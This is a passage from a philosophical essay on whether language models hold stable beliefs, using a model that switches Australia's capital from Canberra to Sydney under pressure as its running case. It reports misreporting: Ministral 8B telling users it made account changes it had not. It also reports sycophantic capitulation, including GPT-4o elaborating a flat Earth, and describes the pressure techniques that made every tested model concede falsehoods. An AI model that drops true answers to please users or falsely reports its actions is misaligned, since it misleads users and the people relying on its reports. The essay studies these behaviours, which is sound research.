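Gemma's tendency to keep its own answers makes one of Kim and Khashabi's results more surprising. When a user objects, the transcript shows the original answer as the model's own, which should make the model less likely to drop it. Yet most of the models they tested dropped it more often after an objection than when asked to judge the two answers side by side.

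### Dependent beliefs and later actions

There appears to be no published experiment in which a model concedes that Australia's capital is Sydney and is then asked whether parliament sits in Canberra and whether parliament sits in the capital. The closest evidence is about what models do after their stated views change.

In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers inserted a statement of belief, disbelief or neutrality just before giving an agent a web task. Agents with the statement of belief performed 5.9 web actions on average, compared with about 7.3 in each of the other two conditions. A stance in the context can therefore affect more than the model's next sentence, though here the researchers supplied the stance, rather than a user getting the model to express it. In the debates that Geng and colleagues studied, Claude-4-Sonnet's tool choices shifted even more often than its stated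 views, the opposite of what we would expect if only its words had changed.

Basta and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a second experiment. Models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule under pressure, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in conversation. Ministral 8B told users it had made changes when it hadn't. These models' actions did differ from what they said, but a model following an explicit rule in its prompt is different from a model still believing a fact it has just denied.

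Even the questions about parliament would be hard to interpret on their own. A model that answered yes to both might still believe that Canberra is the capital. Or it might have accepted that Sydney is the capital without working out what else had to change, as happened when Hase and colleagues edited single facts in a model. Consistent answers wouldn't prove sincerity either, because an employee who pretends to believe that the meeting is on Tuesday will also book the room for Tuesday.

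Researchers can also look for the belief by asking again without the pressure, as in the MASK honesty test, or by training a probe on the model's internal activations. But the parliament questions would be much more informative with a comparison. The experimenter could give one instance the false claim about Sydney through a source it has good reason to trust, and give another instance the same claim through a user who merely insists. If the answers about parliament changed only in the first conversation, that would show the model can carry the revision through to related answers, and concealment would be a much better explanation of why it hadn't done so for the user.

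## The case that there is no stable belief to revise

A model can conceal what it believes about Australia's capital only if it believes something about it. Sceptics doubt that it does. On their view, a model that says Canberra, then Sydney, then Canberra again has neither revised a belief nor hidden one, because it was never in a state that lasted long enough to count as believing either answer. Their argument runs:

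1. A belief stays fixed unless relevant evidence arrives.
2. Models' answers change when no relevant evidence has arrived.
3. So models lack stable beliefs.

The argument has a gap because one premise is about beliefs and the other is about answers. The employee who goes along with the wrong date for a meeting changes his answer without evidence but keeps his belief. To close the gap, the sceptic has to add the premise that a model's answers reveal whatever beliefs it has, and anyone who thinks models merely placate users will deny this. Both of the original premises are also weaker than they look.

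### How fixed a belief has to be

People often change their beliefs without evidence. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is Australia's capital can forget it, and a football fan can talk herself into expecting a win. We don't conclude that they never believed anything. Perhaps beliefs should change only in response to evidence, but people can fail to meet that standard and still have beliefs.

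People's reports of their beliefs are inconsistent too. Jessica's blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) recounts a talk about how language models make decisions, at which an audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but it doesn't help much if models are far less consistent than people. We therefore need some idea of how much consistency belief requires.

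In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account on which having a belief is a matter of degree. For example, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous is just being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A believer might keep her opinion from a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair. She might even wear a pair to repel a suitor, which makes sense only if she finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel's account treats beliefs like personality traits. An extravert can have a quiet evening but wouldn't be quiet every evening, and some people are neither clearly extraverts nor clearly not.

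Some of the dispositions that make up a belief are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that a system with no experiences could be an in-between case of a believer at best. To set that question aside, he defines a substitute, belief\*, that leaves consciousness out. A language model believes\* that p if:

- it consistently affirms p when someone asks directly;
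- it often affirms p when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies p or claims not to know, and rarely denies what plainly follows from p and its other beliefs\*;
- it commonly draws conclusions from p and its other beliefs\* when they matter to what it writes next;
- all of this is relatively stable, unless new evidence against p arrives.

The last condition is a weaker and much more plausible version of the sceptic's premise. It also has to be applied to one belief at a time. Schwitzgebel thinks that the models he tried in 2025 generally failed his conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 reversed itself on whether waffles are better than eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron, counted along the row, and finished with cobalt. But he thought the models did very well on common knowledge, such as that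 Paris is the capital of France, and he warns against making the conditions too strict, since people are far from consistent. A model's inconsistency about waffles is no reason to deny that it believes\* Paris is the capital of France.

A model that switches from Canberra to Sydney at the first objection clearly does worse on the stability condition than one that doesn't, but it may still meet the other four conditions when nobody is objecting. The objection might remove the model's disposition to say Canberra, or it might only interfere with it, as the sensitive friend does. Which of these is true depends on what the model would do in many other situations.

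### Debates and long books

The sceptic must also show that models change their answers without relevant evidence. Geng and colleagues report the largest shifts. They had models from different developers debate moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety questions. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views.

But debates contain arguments, and an argument could easily change an answer to the study's questions. The instructions for generating the dilemmas called for several plausible options and no obviously correct one. In one dilemma, a group of street artists has a permit to assemble but not to use loudspeakers, and the city must decide whether to let their performance go ahead. Geng and colleagues chose cases on which the models disagreed, and made them pick one of two sides without hedging. An agent that was completely undecided after such a debate and had to pick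 a side would switch about half the time.

That can't be the whole explanation. When Geng and colleagues let GPT-5 answer on a scale from 0 to 100, it moved 29.2 points on average away from the side it had started on, which means many of its changes were more than slight. In another version of the experiment, one model tried to persuade the other with a particular technique. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its views when the persuader relied on information and 64.4% when it cited the agreement of admired or high-status people. For Claude-4-Sonnet the figures were 27.2% and 15.1%. The opinions of people one respects may be some evidence on a moral question, but they are probably much weaker evidence than the relevant facts. Claude's answers therefore look more like a response to reasons than GPT-5's do.

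In a separate experiment, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and rent control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. In their abstract, Geng and colleagues attribute this to reading texts from the opposing position, but the figure is an average over seven conservative texts, which changed 34% of its answers on average, and seven progressive texts, which changed 20%. In *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary published by AIhub, the study's lead author stresses that the shifts followed the politics of the text, which rules out random variation as the main cause.

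To test whether the models were responding to what the texts said about each issue, Geng and colleagues replaced the most relevant sentences with a redaction notice. On a smaller set of topics and texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative material, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. Yet Grok 4 also changed 76.7% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, so the specific content clearly had an effect. General framing can also be relevant, since a long defence of tradition gives a reader some reason to oppose a new policy that it never mentions.

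The better objection to Grok 4 is that its training data probably already contained these arguments. The texts included Marx's *Capital* and Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and a training set of trillions of words very likely includes both works or a great deal of discussion of them. A reader who has already taken Burke into account shouldn't change her politics each time she rereads him. The sceptic seems right here that the answers moved further than the evidence warranted.

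But the experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the answers expressed beliefs. Grok 4 had to summarise the parts of the text that captured its spirit, then take the survey in the same context. It may have gone on answering in the spirit of the text, as a student might after an hour of explaining Burke. If so, its answers changed without evidence, and we can't conclude anything from them about what it believed.

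### Pressure with no evidence in it

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) define a core belief as a commitment that many others depend on, so that giving it up would force wide revisions. They tried to get models to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2+2=5. Their challenges contained no evidence about these subjects.

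The user's messages argued that a model has no real knowledge because it only repeats patterns in its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, exploited whatever the model had already conceded, or criticised its style of arguing. All eight models from 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. The user would get a model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, then present the claim about Barcelona as a test of that trust. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described ships receding into haze and a sun circling overhead like a lamp.

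Newer models did much better. In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five domains. GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of 65 turns. It offered to reason from a flat Earth as a premise but refused to assert it. Opus 4.6 identified the steps in the user's manipulation, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was ending the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, then retracted the claim when the user pressed for a final commitment.

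This result changed when the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly and tried again. After a long argument, it withdrew its claim that the Moon landing happened and put the probability at 50%, if it had to give a number. In the latest version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model concede, including the three that had resisted. The resistant models first conceded that they could not check their own reasoning without relying on it. The user then pressed them to accept that they could not rule out any particular claim. When that failed, the user described the ways the model kept defending its position, and the model then gave in.

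These changes happened without evidence about the Earth, the Moon or arithmetic, so they support the sceptic's premise better than the debates do. How much they support it depends on what counts as giving way. Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way if it endorses the falsehood or suspends judgment even once in five runs, so their method can show that a commitment is breakable but not how often it breaks. Five runs of a 20-turn conversation give a model 100 opportunities to give way. If the turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance of giving way on each would do so at least once 87% of the time, but they are not independent, since earlier concessions stay in the conversation.

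Claiming to suspend judgment in response to a sceptical argument is also weak evidence of having no belief. A philosophy student who can't refute the suggestion that she is dreaming may say that she suspends judgment about whether she has hands, but then pick up her pen, which suggests she still believes she has them. To test whether GPT-5.2 had lost its view of the Moon landing, we could ask it to write a history of the space programme in the same conversation and check whether it presents the landing as fact.

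Sokol and colleagues draw a different lesson from human psychology, that people protect their core beliefs. They expect a person to say "I can't answer your argument, but I still think the Earth is round", and point out that no model responded this way when it gave in. But their definitions guarantee this result, because a model that responded this way would not have counted as giving in. They also say that the study doesn't establish a difference between people and models, because they didn't test people in the same conversations.

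An early version of the paper concluded that current models lack a key component of human cognition. The latest version concludes only that models did not protect these five claims against every challenge in the protocol. It also drops the suggestion that resistance doesn't count if developers trained it in. Sokol and colleagues now allow that a commitment from post-training could be as central as any other, and propose to judge it by whether it holds up against unfamiliar challenges. This seems right, since people also acquire many of their firmest beliefs from teachers who meant to instill them.

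The sceptic's argument is about belief, and a belief does not have to be a core belief. Makinson's screened revision gives an agent core beliefs that no input can remove, but AGM does not require any. Given the right input, an AGM agent can give up any belief that isn't a logical truth, but it still holds that belief until then. A model that gives up the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain after eight turns of pressure could have believed it for the first seven.

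### A choice that no one wrote down

In the experiments described so far, someone was trying to change the model's mind. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for instability without that pressure. They had a model play a version of twenty questions. They told it to secretly pick one item from a list of ten numbers, or of ten things such as animals. A second model then tried to identify the item by asking yes-or-no questions.

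After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added a side question to the copy, asking which item the model had picked. The game itself continued without the side question or its answer. The drift rate is the number of times the reported target changed, divided by the number of turns:

| Model that picked the target | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, things |
|---|---|---|
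| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 (ByteDance) | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In nearly every game, the reported target changed at least once. Random sampling explains little of this, because Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different number after every turn, so its answer changed more often than it would have through random picks.

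The changes did not always show in the game. A model that checked GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers found no contradictions, which is possible because several items usually fit the answers given so far. If GPT-4o has said only that its animal is a bear with some white fur, its target can change from a polar bear to a panda without anybody noticing.

Luo and colleagues describe this as a lack of stable internal beliefs, but an arbitrary choice is not a belief about the world. Canberra was the capital of Australia before anyone asked the model, and many of the texts it was trained on state this. Its weights therefore carry that information into every conversation. But there was no fact about which number the model had picked until it picked one, and if it never did, the side question has no correct answer. The model is then a little like someone asked to recall a card she never chose. She may well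 name a different card each time, even though her beliefs about the world are as stable as anyone else's.

Still, the result is some evidence about how well models retain what they don't write down. The text at each turn includes the point where the model was supposed to choose, so an early choice could in principle have left a trace in the activations there for later turns to use. The models seem to have made poor use of any such trace. So if a model forms a belief during a conversation without writing it down, such as a suspicion that the user is lying about being a doctor, we can't assume it still has that belief three turns later.

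Luo and colleagues report that the drift goes away when the conversation states which target the model selected, though they give no drift rates for this condition. A commitment can apparently last once it is in the text, as one would expect if the believer is tied to a single conversation. They also trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their values at the first side question. This cut its drift rate from 37% to 14%, but its yes-or-no answers contradicted one another in every game, both before and after training. The model learned to reply more steadily to the side question without learning to play as though it had a target, so a steady reply is not enough to show that the model has a steady underlying state.

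### Irrational or arational

If the sceptic is right that models often change their answers for no good reason, the models may be either irrational or arational, a distinction Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) draw in *Are Language Models Rational?*. An irrational system breaks norms of rationality that apply to it, like a person who believes a contradiction. An arational system is one to which no such norms apply, like a toaster, which nobody criticises for being inconsistent.

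Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a language model has beliefs depends partly on what its internal states are for. They assume for the sake of argument that these states represent the world. That isn't enough for belief, because imagining also represents things. If someone falsely imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective for being false, but a belief with the same content would be, even if it made her more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, and a state with some other standard isn't a belief.

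In pretraining, a model's internal states function properly if they help it assign the right probabilities to the next token, whether or not they are true. Some of these states may amount to a picture of the world, and an accurate picture will often improve predictions. But if a simpler, false picture predicted the training text better, the false picture would be the one functioning properly. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs.

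They think that post-training can change this. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the further function of being true, and so can become beliefs. A camera could have the same effect by making the model's states respond to its surroundings. Training on text could also do this if developers chose the text because it was true, but not if it merely happened to be true.

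Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that human raters reward what they think is true, not necessarily what is true. The evidence on sycophancy makes this worse, because raters sometimes reward agreement as well. If the function of a model's states is to earn approval, and truth is only one way to earn it, then those states resemble the pretrained model's picture of the world, which was useful when true but not defective when false. One could reply that a state can have more than one function. Since raters mostly prefer correct answers, truth could be part of the standard for a model's states about Canberra even if pleasing the user is another part.

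Hofweber and colleagues also show how to calculate a credence from a model's probabilities. Ask it "Is it the case that p?", and let a be the total probability of all replies that assent and d the total probability of all replies that dissent. The model's credence in p is

a / (a + d).

On one proposed measure, a model's credence is its probability of answering yes divided by its probability of answering either yes or no. If the model would say yes to Canberra with probability 0.6, no with probability 0.15, and something evasive otherwise, its credence is 0.8. This calculation works for any model, including a pretrained one, which the measure's proposers say has no beliefs, so being able to compute a credence doesn't answer the sceptic. The measure also doesn't distinguish belief from placating the user. Its proposers intend it only for "revealed belief" and say that it fails for a model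 that answers contrary to what it believes.

Because of this distinction, sceptics can't use violations of the AGM postulates as evidence that models have no beliefs. Postulates such as Inclusion and Vacuity apply to the revision of a belief set, so saying that a model violates them assumes that it has beliefs.

Even if a model has beliefs, norms for revising them may not apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish norms for beliefs at a single time, such as not believing contradictions, from norms for how beliefs should change. In 2024 they held that only the first kind applied to suitably trained models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model that cannot perceive anything. On that view, a model that switches from believing Australia's capital is Canberra to believing it is Sydney breaks no norm by switching. It would break one if it then also believed that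 parliament sits in Canberra and that parliament sits in the capital, because its beliefs at any one time must be consistent, however it formed them.

That restriction seems too strong. They mention that people get evidence from each other through communication as well as perception, but the changes to models they discuss are ones that developers make by editing or retraining the weights. A user who writes that the capital is Sydney is also communicating. If the model has beliefs that aim at truth, it should arguably consider how good her message is as evidence.

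It is also hard to tell whether inconsistent answers show irrationality, because the text that models learn from constantly contradicts itself. A model that gives such answers may be reasoning poorly or accurately modeling its training data. To distinguish the two, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

The sceptic does better to treat failures of rationality as reasons to doubt that rational norms apply to a system, rather than as violations of those norms. If a system's answers followed no rational pattern at all, an interpretationist would have no reason to attribute beliefs to it. But this argument works only if the failures are very widespread, and even the models in *AGM-Bench* mostly avoided contradicting themselves.

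## The case that beliefs belong to a conversation and not to a model

Suppose Claude agrees with one user that the capital of Australia is Sydney and tells another that it is Canberra. One person who said both would be confused or lying, but if two people each gave one of these answers, they would disagree without either being inconsistent. Several philosophers think that two conversations with one model are more like two people. On their view, asking whether the model has stable beliefs is asking about the wrong thing, because the beliefs, if there are any, belong to something that exists only within a conversation.

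### What a user is talking to

Chalmers separates the question of what has the beliefs from the question of whether they are really beliefs. He defines a system as having a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists hold that this is all there is to believing p, but someone who thinks belief also requires an inner representation can use the term without agreeing that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The drawback is that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose map is enough to give it quasi-beliefs about the space an apartment occupies.

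Chalmers considers four things that might have a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons:

- The model, meaning the architecture and the weights. Like a recipe, it is abstract and could exist without anyone ever using it. It doesn't change during a conversation, and its outputs vary so much between conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits them all.
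- A hardware instance, meaning particular machines running the model. One data centre may process the question about the capital and another the user's objection, and each machine handles many other conversations at the same time.
- A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread, meaning a series of instances in which each receives the conversation history from the one before. Chatbot services sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, for example to one that reasons at greater length. The switch ends the virtual instance but not the thread.

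Chalmers chooses the thread, which is spread over many machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his point that an Amazon shopping cart is also spread over many machines and is no less real for it. He also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which some characters have one personality at work and another at home. If the office self thinks Australia's capital is Sydney and the home self thinks it is Canberra, each can still be consistent.

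Congdon objects that even a thread is too coarse a unit. Many models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a different selection of weights, and he expects that two models taking turns token by token would still produce a coherent reply. He proposes that threads, if they exist at all, last no longer than it takes to produce one token. If he were right, no model could revise a belief, because nothing would last from a user's objection to the model's new answer. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that in a mixture of experts every token still passes through the same attention layers, which carry information forward from earlier tokens.

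He also objects that one prompt can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, as when a user tells it to play a villain. But actors play villains too, and nobody thinks their beliefs have changed. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, and in which playing historical figures left a model's internal representations of truth largely intact. The best interpretation of these conversations attributes some pretence to the model.

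### From quasi-belief to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a model has beliefs in the full sense only if it has both internal representations of the world and dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers used probes on the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using information about the board that was already in its activations, not computed by the probes.

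Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less conclusive. Coding agents make plans and carry them out over many steps, but their users set the goals, and each session starts without memories of the last. The most serious threat, in their view, is that models' behaviour changes with wording, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing a single goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, someone who asks for a poem one day and a game of chess the next has dealt with two agents, and the agent that plays chess has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. Dividing the model into sessions doesn't explain the inconsistency in the Canberra exchange, because both answers come from one session. Goldstein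 and Levinstein would have to say that the agent in that session changed its mind or lied.

Placing belief in the conversation answers an objection drawn from the philosopher Grace Helton. She argues that you have a belief only if you ought to change it in response to strong counterevidence, and that you ought to do this only if you can. The information about Canberra in a model's fixed weights fails this test, but the model's activations change as evidence arrives in the conversation. A model could therefore have occurrent beliefs, which are active in its current processing, even if the lasting information in its weights doesn't count as belief.

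But a short session gives an interpretationist very little evidence. A session of one question and one answer is consistent whatever the answer is. To explain anything, a belief also has to help predict what the same instance would say next, for example if the user asked where parliament sits.

### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the believer in the exchange between the user and the model. They call this believer a character, a person-like thing that a model simulates, such as the helpful assistant that most users meet. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, by contrast, thinks that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor at each appointment, and the doctors don't become one person however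 detailed their notes are. Keeling and Street reply that two instances of one model are much more alike than two doctors. If the new doctor had all the memories and dispositions of the old one, they argue, she would plausibly continue the old one's mental life.

Keeling and Street's main argument uses Dennett's idea of a real pattern. On this account, mental states are real if attributing them lets us predict behaviour more efficiently, accurately and robustly than we could from lower-level facts. They test the idea on a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can use the Queen's desires to predict what Roberta will say. But he can predict this equally well from Roberta's own beliefs and desires, which also let him predict what she will do if the players break off to argue about the rules. So only the two players have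 minds, not their characters. Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*, has no mind either, because physics is enough to predict what it does.

Keeling and Street argue that chatbots differ from both cases. They find no coherent mind behind the assistant that could play Roberta's part, since several models may contribute to one conversation, and models often don't produce anything that looks like psychology outside a dialogue. Unlike Wilson, the assistant replies, so two observers can check their predictions about it against the same answers.

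This makes a plausible case for anyone who accepts interpretationism, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument. But their standard can also count against belief. They concede that if a user types "You are a pirate" and gets some pirate talk, "the model predicts text" may explain the reply just as well. Similarly, if a model in a conversation about Australia's capital always answers with the last city the user named, that simple rule predicts its answers better than any belief about the capital would. The character would then have no belief about the capital, though it might have many other beliefs.

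### Instances and personas

Beckmann and Butlin approach the question by looking at how models work. When a model processes a token, its attention heads retrieve information that it computed at earlier tokens and stored in a cache. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions).

Some of what passes along these links never appears in the text. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. This seems to refute Birch's claim that the transcript is the only thing connecting one step of a conversation to the next.

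This is also why Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. A new model that takes over a conversation can't use the old model's cache. It has to build its own from the transcript, and if the switch came after the words "His hunger", it might settle on a different rhyme. They conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession. When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server usually has to rebuild the cache too, but the result is almost identical. The argument is strongest for unstated plans and suspicions. It matters less for the Canberra answer, because the new model can read that answer in the transcript and has probably learned the same fact in training.

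Even a single instance can change character. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Pushing the activations in that direction strengthens the trait. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions, which they think may correspond to a region in the space of such traits. One example of a persona is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious entity that some users believe has emerged in their conversations. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, questions about the model's own experience gradually moved Qwen 3 32B away from its assistant persona until it talked like Aura. When the researchers kept its activations close to the assistant persona, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

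This suggests two more candidates for the believer. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation that shifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. On the model-persona view, every appearance of Aura in any conversation with the same model belongs to one mind, so a user who lost her account and got the same model to adopt the Aura persona again would be talking to the same Aura as before.

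Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views, but they raise serious objections to both persona views. The instance-persona view treats a new persona as a new mind, but most people think the railway worker Phineas Gage was still the same man after an iron rod went through his brain and changed him drastically. A new persona can also access everything the old one stored in the cache, so the new mind would start out with another mind's memories. On the model-persona view, if two users convincingly tell Aura contradictory things about a recent event, one mind believes both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that Aura's beliefs differ between branches.

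The model-persona view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and it is not yet clear that they do. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin themselves regard the evidence as preliminary. It also raises doubts about whether the ordinary notion of an AI covers activation vectors or persona regions. The uncertainty about boundaries seems the more serious problem, since a theory of what minds are made of doesn't have to use ordinary notions.

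### How much disagreement the view removes

The conversation view works best when two conversations have received different information. Suppose that every conversation with a model starts from the same belief set K. One user gives it good reason to accept p, and another gives it good reason to accept ¬p. By the Success postulate,

p ∈ K\*p and ¬p ∈ K\*¬p.

The two conversations must now disagree, and each has revised its beliefs correctly.

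Assigning beliefs to conversations helps much less when two new conversations begin with the same question about Australia's capital and one produces Canberra and the other Sydney. Until the software picks different tokens, both instances have the same weights, the same text and, apart from rounding errors, the same activations, so any belief they had about the capital at that point was the same. Someone could reply that each instance forms its belief by answering, so that a random draw makes one believe the capital is Canberra and the other believe it is Sydney. A model might settle on a secret number that way, but it is a strange way to acquire a belief about geography. It seems more natural to say that both instances began with the same uncertain opinion. Researchers can test whether a single credence fits the answers.

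Rewording the question causes a similar problem. The two instances have different texts, so their beliefs can differ from the start. But a paraphrase provides no evidence about Australia, and we would still want to know why it led to a different belief.

### Replacing the believer

The reversal within one conversation is still inconsistent, since the same virtual instance said Canberra and then Sydney. A defender could reply that the objection replaced the first believer with a new one. But if we can introduce a new believer wherever two answers conflict, no system can ever be inconsistent. No system could learn either, because when a model corrects a mistake after reading an atlas, a better-informed believer would have replaced the old one.

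Evidence that one character has replaced another therefore has to come from something other than the disputed answer. Keeling and Street look at how the later mental states arose from the earlier ones. They think a character can survive gradual drift, as a child survives growing up, but that a sudden, radical change caused by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) may replace it with another. Beckmann and Butlin look at how much has changed. Their examples involve a new set of values and preferences, not a new opinion about one fact.

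The Canberra exchange seems to contain one believer by either standard. The assistant is as polite and helpful as before, and its new answer responds to what it and the user have just said. The user's objection may have moved the model along the persona vector for sycophancy. But Beckmann and Butlin compare small movements within a region to changes of mood, and a person who becomes more agreeable when challenged doesn't become someone else.

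Researchers could make the limit stricter by deciding in advance what counts as a replacement. Before and after the objection, they could measure the model's persona from its activations and ask it unrelated questions about its values. If only the answer about the capital changed, they should treat the model as one believer. GPT-4o is a harder case because, after accepting under pressure that the Earth is flat, it went on to describe the flat Earth in some detail, though people also adopt strange theories without becoming different people.

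Even if a new believer really did replace the old one, it would start with the same weights and a transcript containing the question, the answer "Canberra" and an unsupported objection. If it concluded from this that Australia's capital is Sydney, it wouldn't have contradicted itself, but it would still have formed a belief on poor evidence.

### Which answers can conflict

The AGM postulates apply to one agent at a time and place no conditions on how its beliefs should relate to another agent's. Deciding what the believer is therefore also decides which pairs of answers can conflict. The table shows when "Canberra" and "Sydney" would belong to the same believer, assuming that an ordinary objection leaves the persona unchanged:

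| Believer | In two separate conversations | Before and after an objection | Before and after a switch of model | Before and after a change of persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware instance | Only on the same hardware | Only on the same hardware | No | Only on the same hardware |
| Virtual instance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thread | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance-persona | No | Yes | No | No |
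| Model-persona | If the persona is the same | Yes | No | No |

Conflicting answers can show a failure of revision only if they appear in the same conversation. Even then, the model instance may have received good evidence between the two answers. It may also have had no belief to revise, because researchers may have planted a first answer that it never believed.

The postulates for repeated revision show why the model still matters even if beliefs belong to conversations. Under DP2, accepting p and then a q that contradicts it must leave the agent with the same beliefs as accepting q alone. A single conversation can follow only one of these paths, so a researcher has to run two from the same opening, one with both inputs and one with only q, and compare the resulting beliefs. On the conversation view, these are two different believers, and the comparison is fair only if they started with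 the same beliefs and the same entrenchment ordering. No one could arrange that with two people, but two instances with the same weights and the same opening text start out almost exactly alike.

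## Does one degree of belief explain a model's answers to different questions

If two new instances of a model start with the same credence about Australia's capital, that credence should affect more than one kind of answer. A model with a credence of 0.7 in Canberra should state a probability near 70% and name Canberra as its best guess. It should accept a bet that wins a dollar if the capital is Canberra and loses a dollar otherwise, but refuse the same bet if the possible loss is three dollars. If one number predicts all these answers, attributing a belief to the model helps explain them. Otherwise, the sceptic's position is much stronger, because the model's "credence" would only be a name for its latest reply.

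The computer scientist Bryan Wilder thinks an agent can't really have beliefs unless its response to one situation helps predict its response to another. He calls this property behavioural coherence. But predictability isn't enough, since a program that prints "Sydney" whatever the user types is perfectly predictable. We have to be able to predict the agent's behaviour by attributing to it a belief and a sensible way of acting on it, as in Dennett's account. Without some standard of what is sensible, we could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires.

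### Two conditions on a reported credence

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that an agent's reported degree of belief should meet if it guides the agent's decisions. The derivation assumes little about the agent's preferences.

Sufficiency requires the model's report to include all the information it has about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives many patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model had information that its report left out. Monotonicity requires that as the model's credence in illness rises, its choices shift towards the actions that are better if the patient is ill.

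Yamin and colleagues gave models four medical tasks, asking for a probability and, in a separate context, a decision. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often only slightly. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting patients' true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Monotonicity clearly failed in only one combination.

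Even a model that met both conditions might not hold the degree of belief it reports. It would behave like a roughly rational agent that holds that degree of belief, but Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated deceiver could behave the same way.

### Sixteen questions about one case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that a model's credence is hidden and that each answer reflects it imperfectly. They then check whether a credence inferred from some answers predicts the others.

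They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Another domain was Werewolf, a game in which some players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest. The model read a transcript from one player's point of view and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model read about two conditions of a social science experiment and had to predict which had produced the higher average result.

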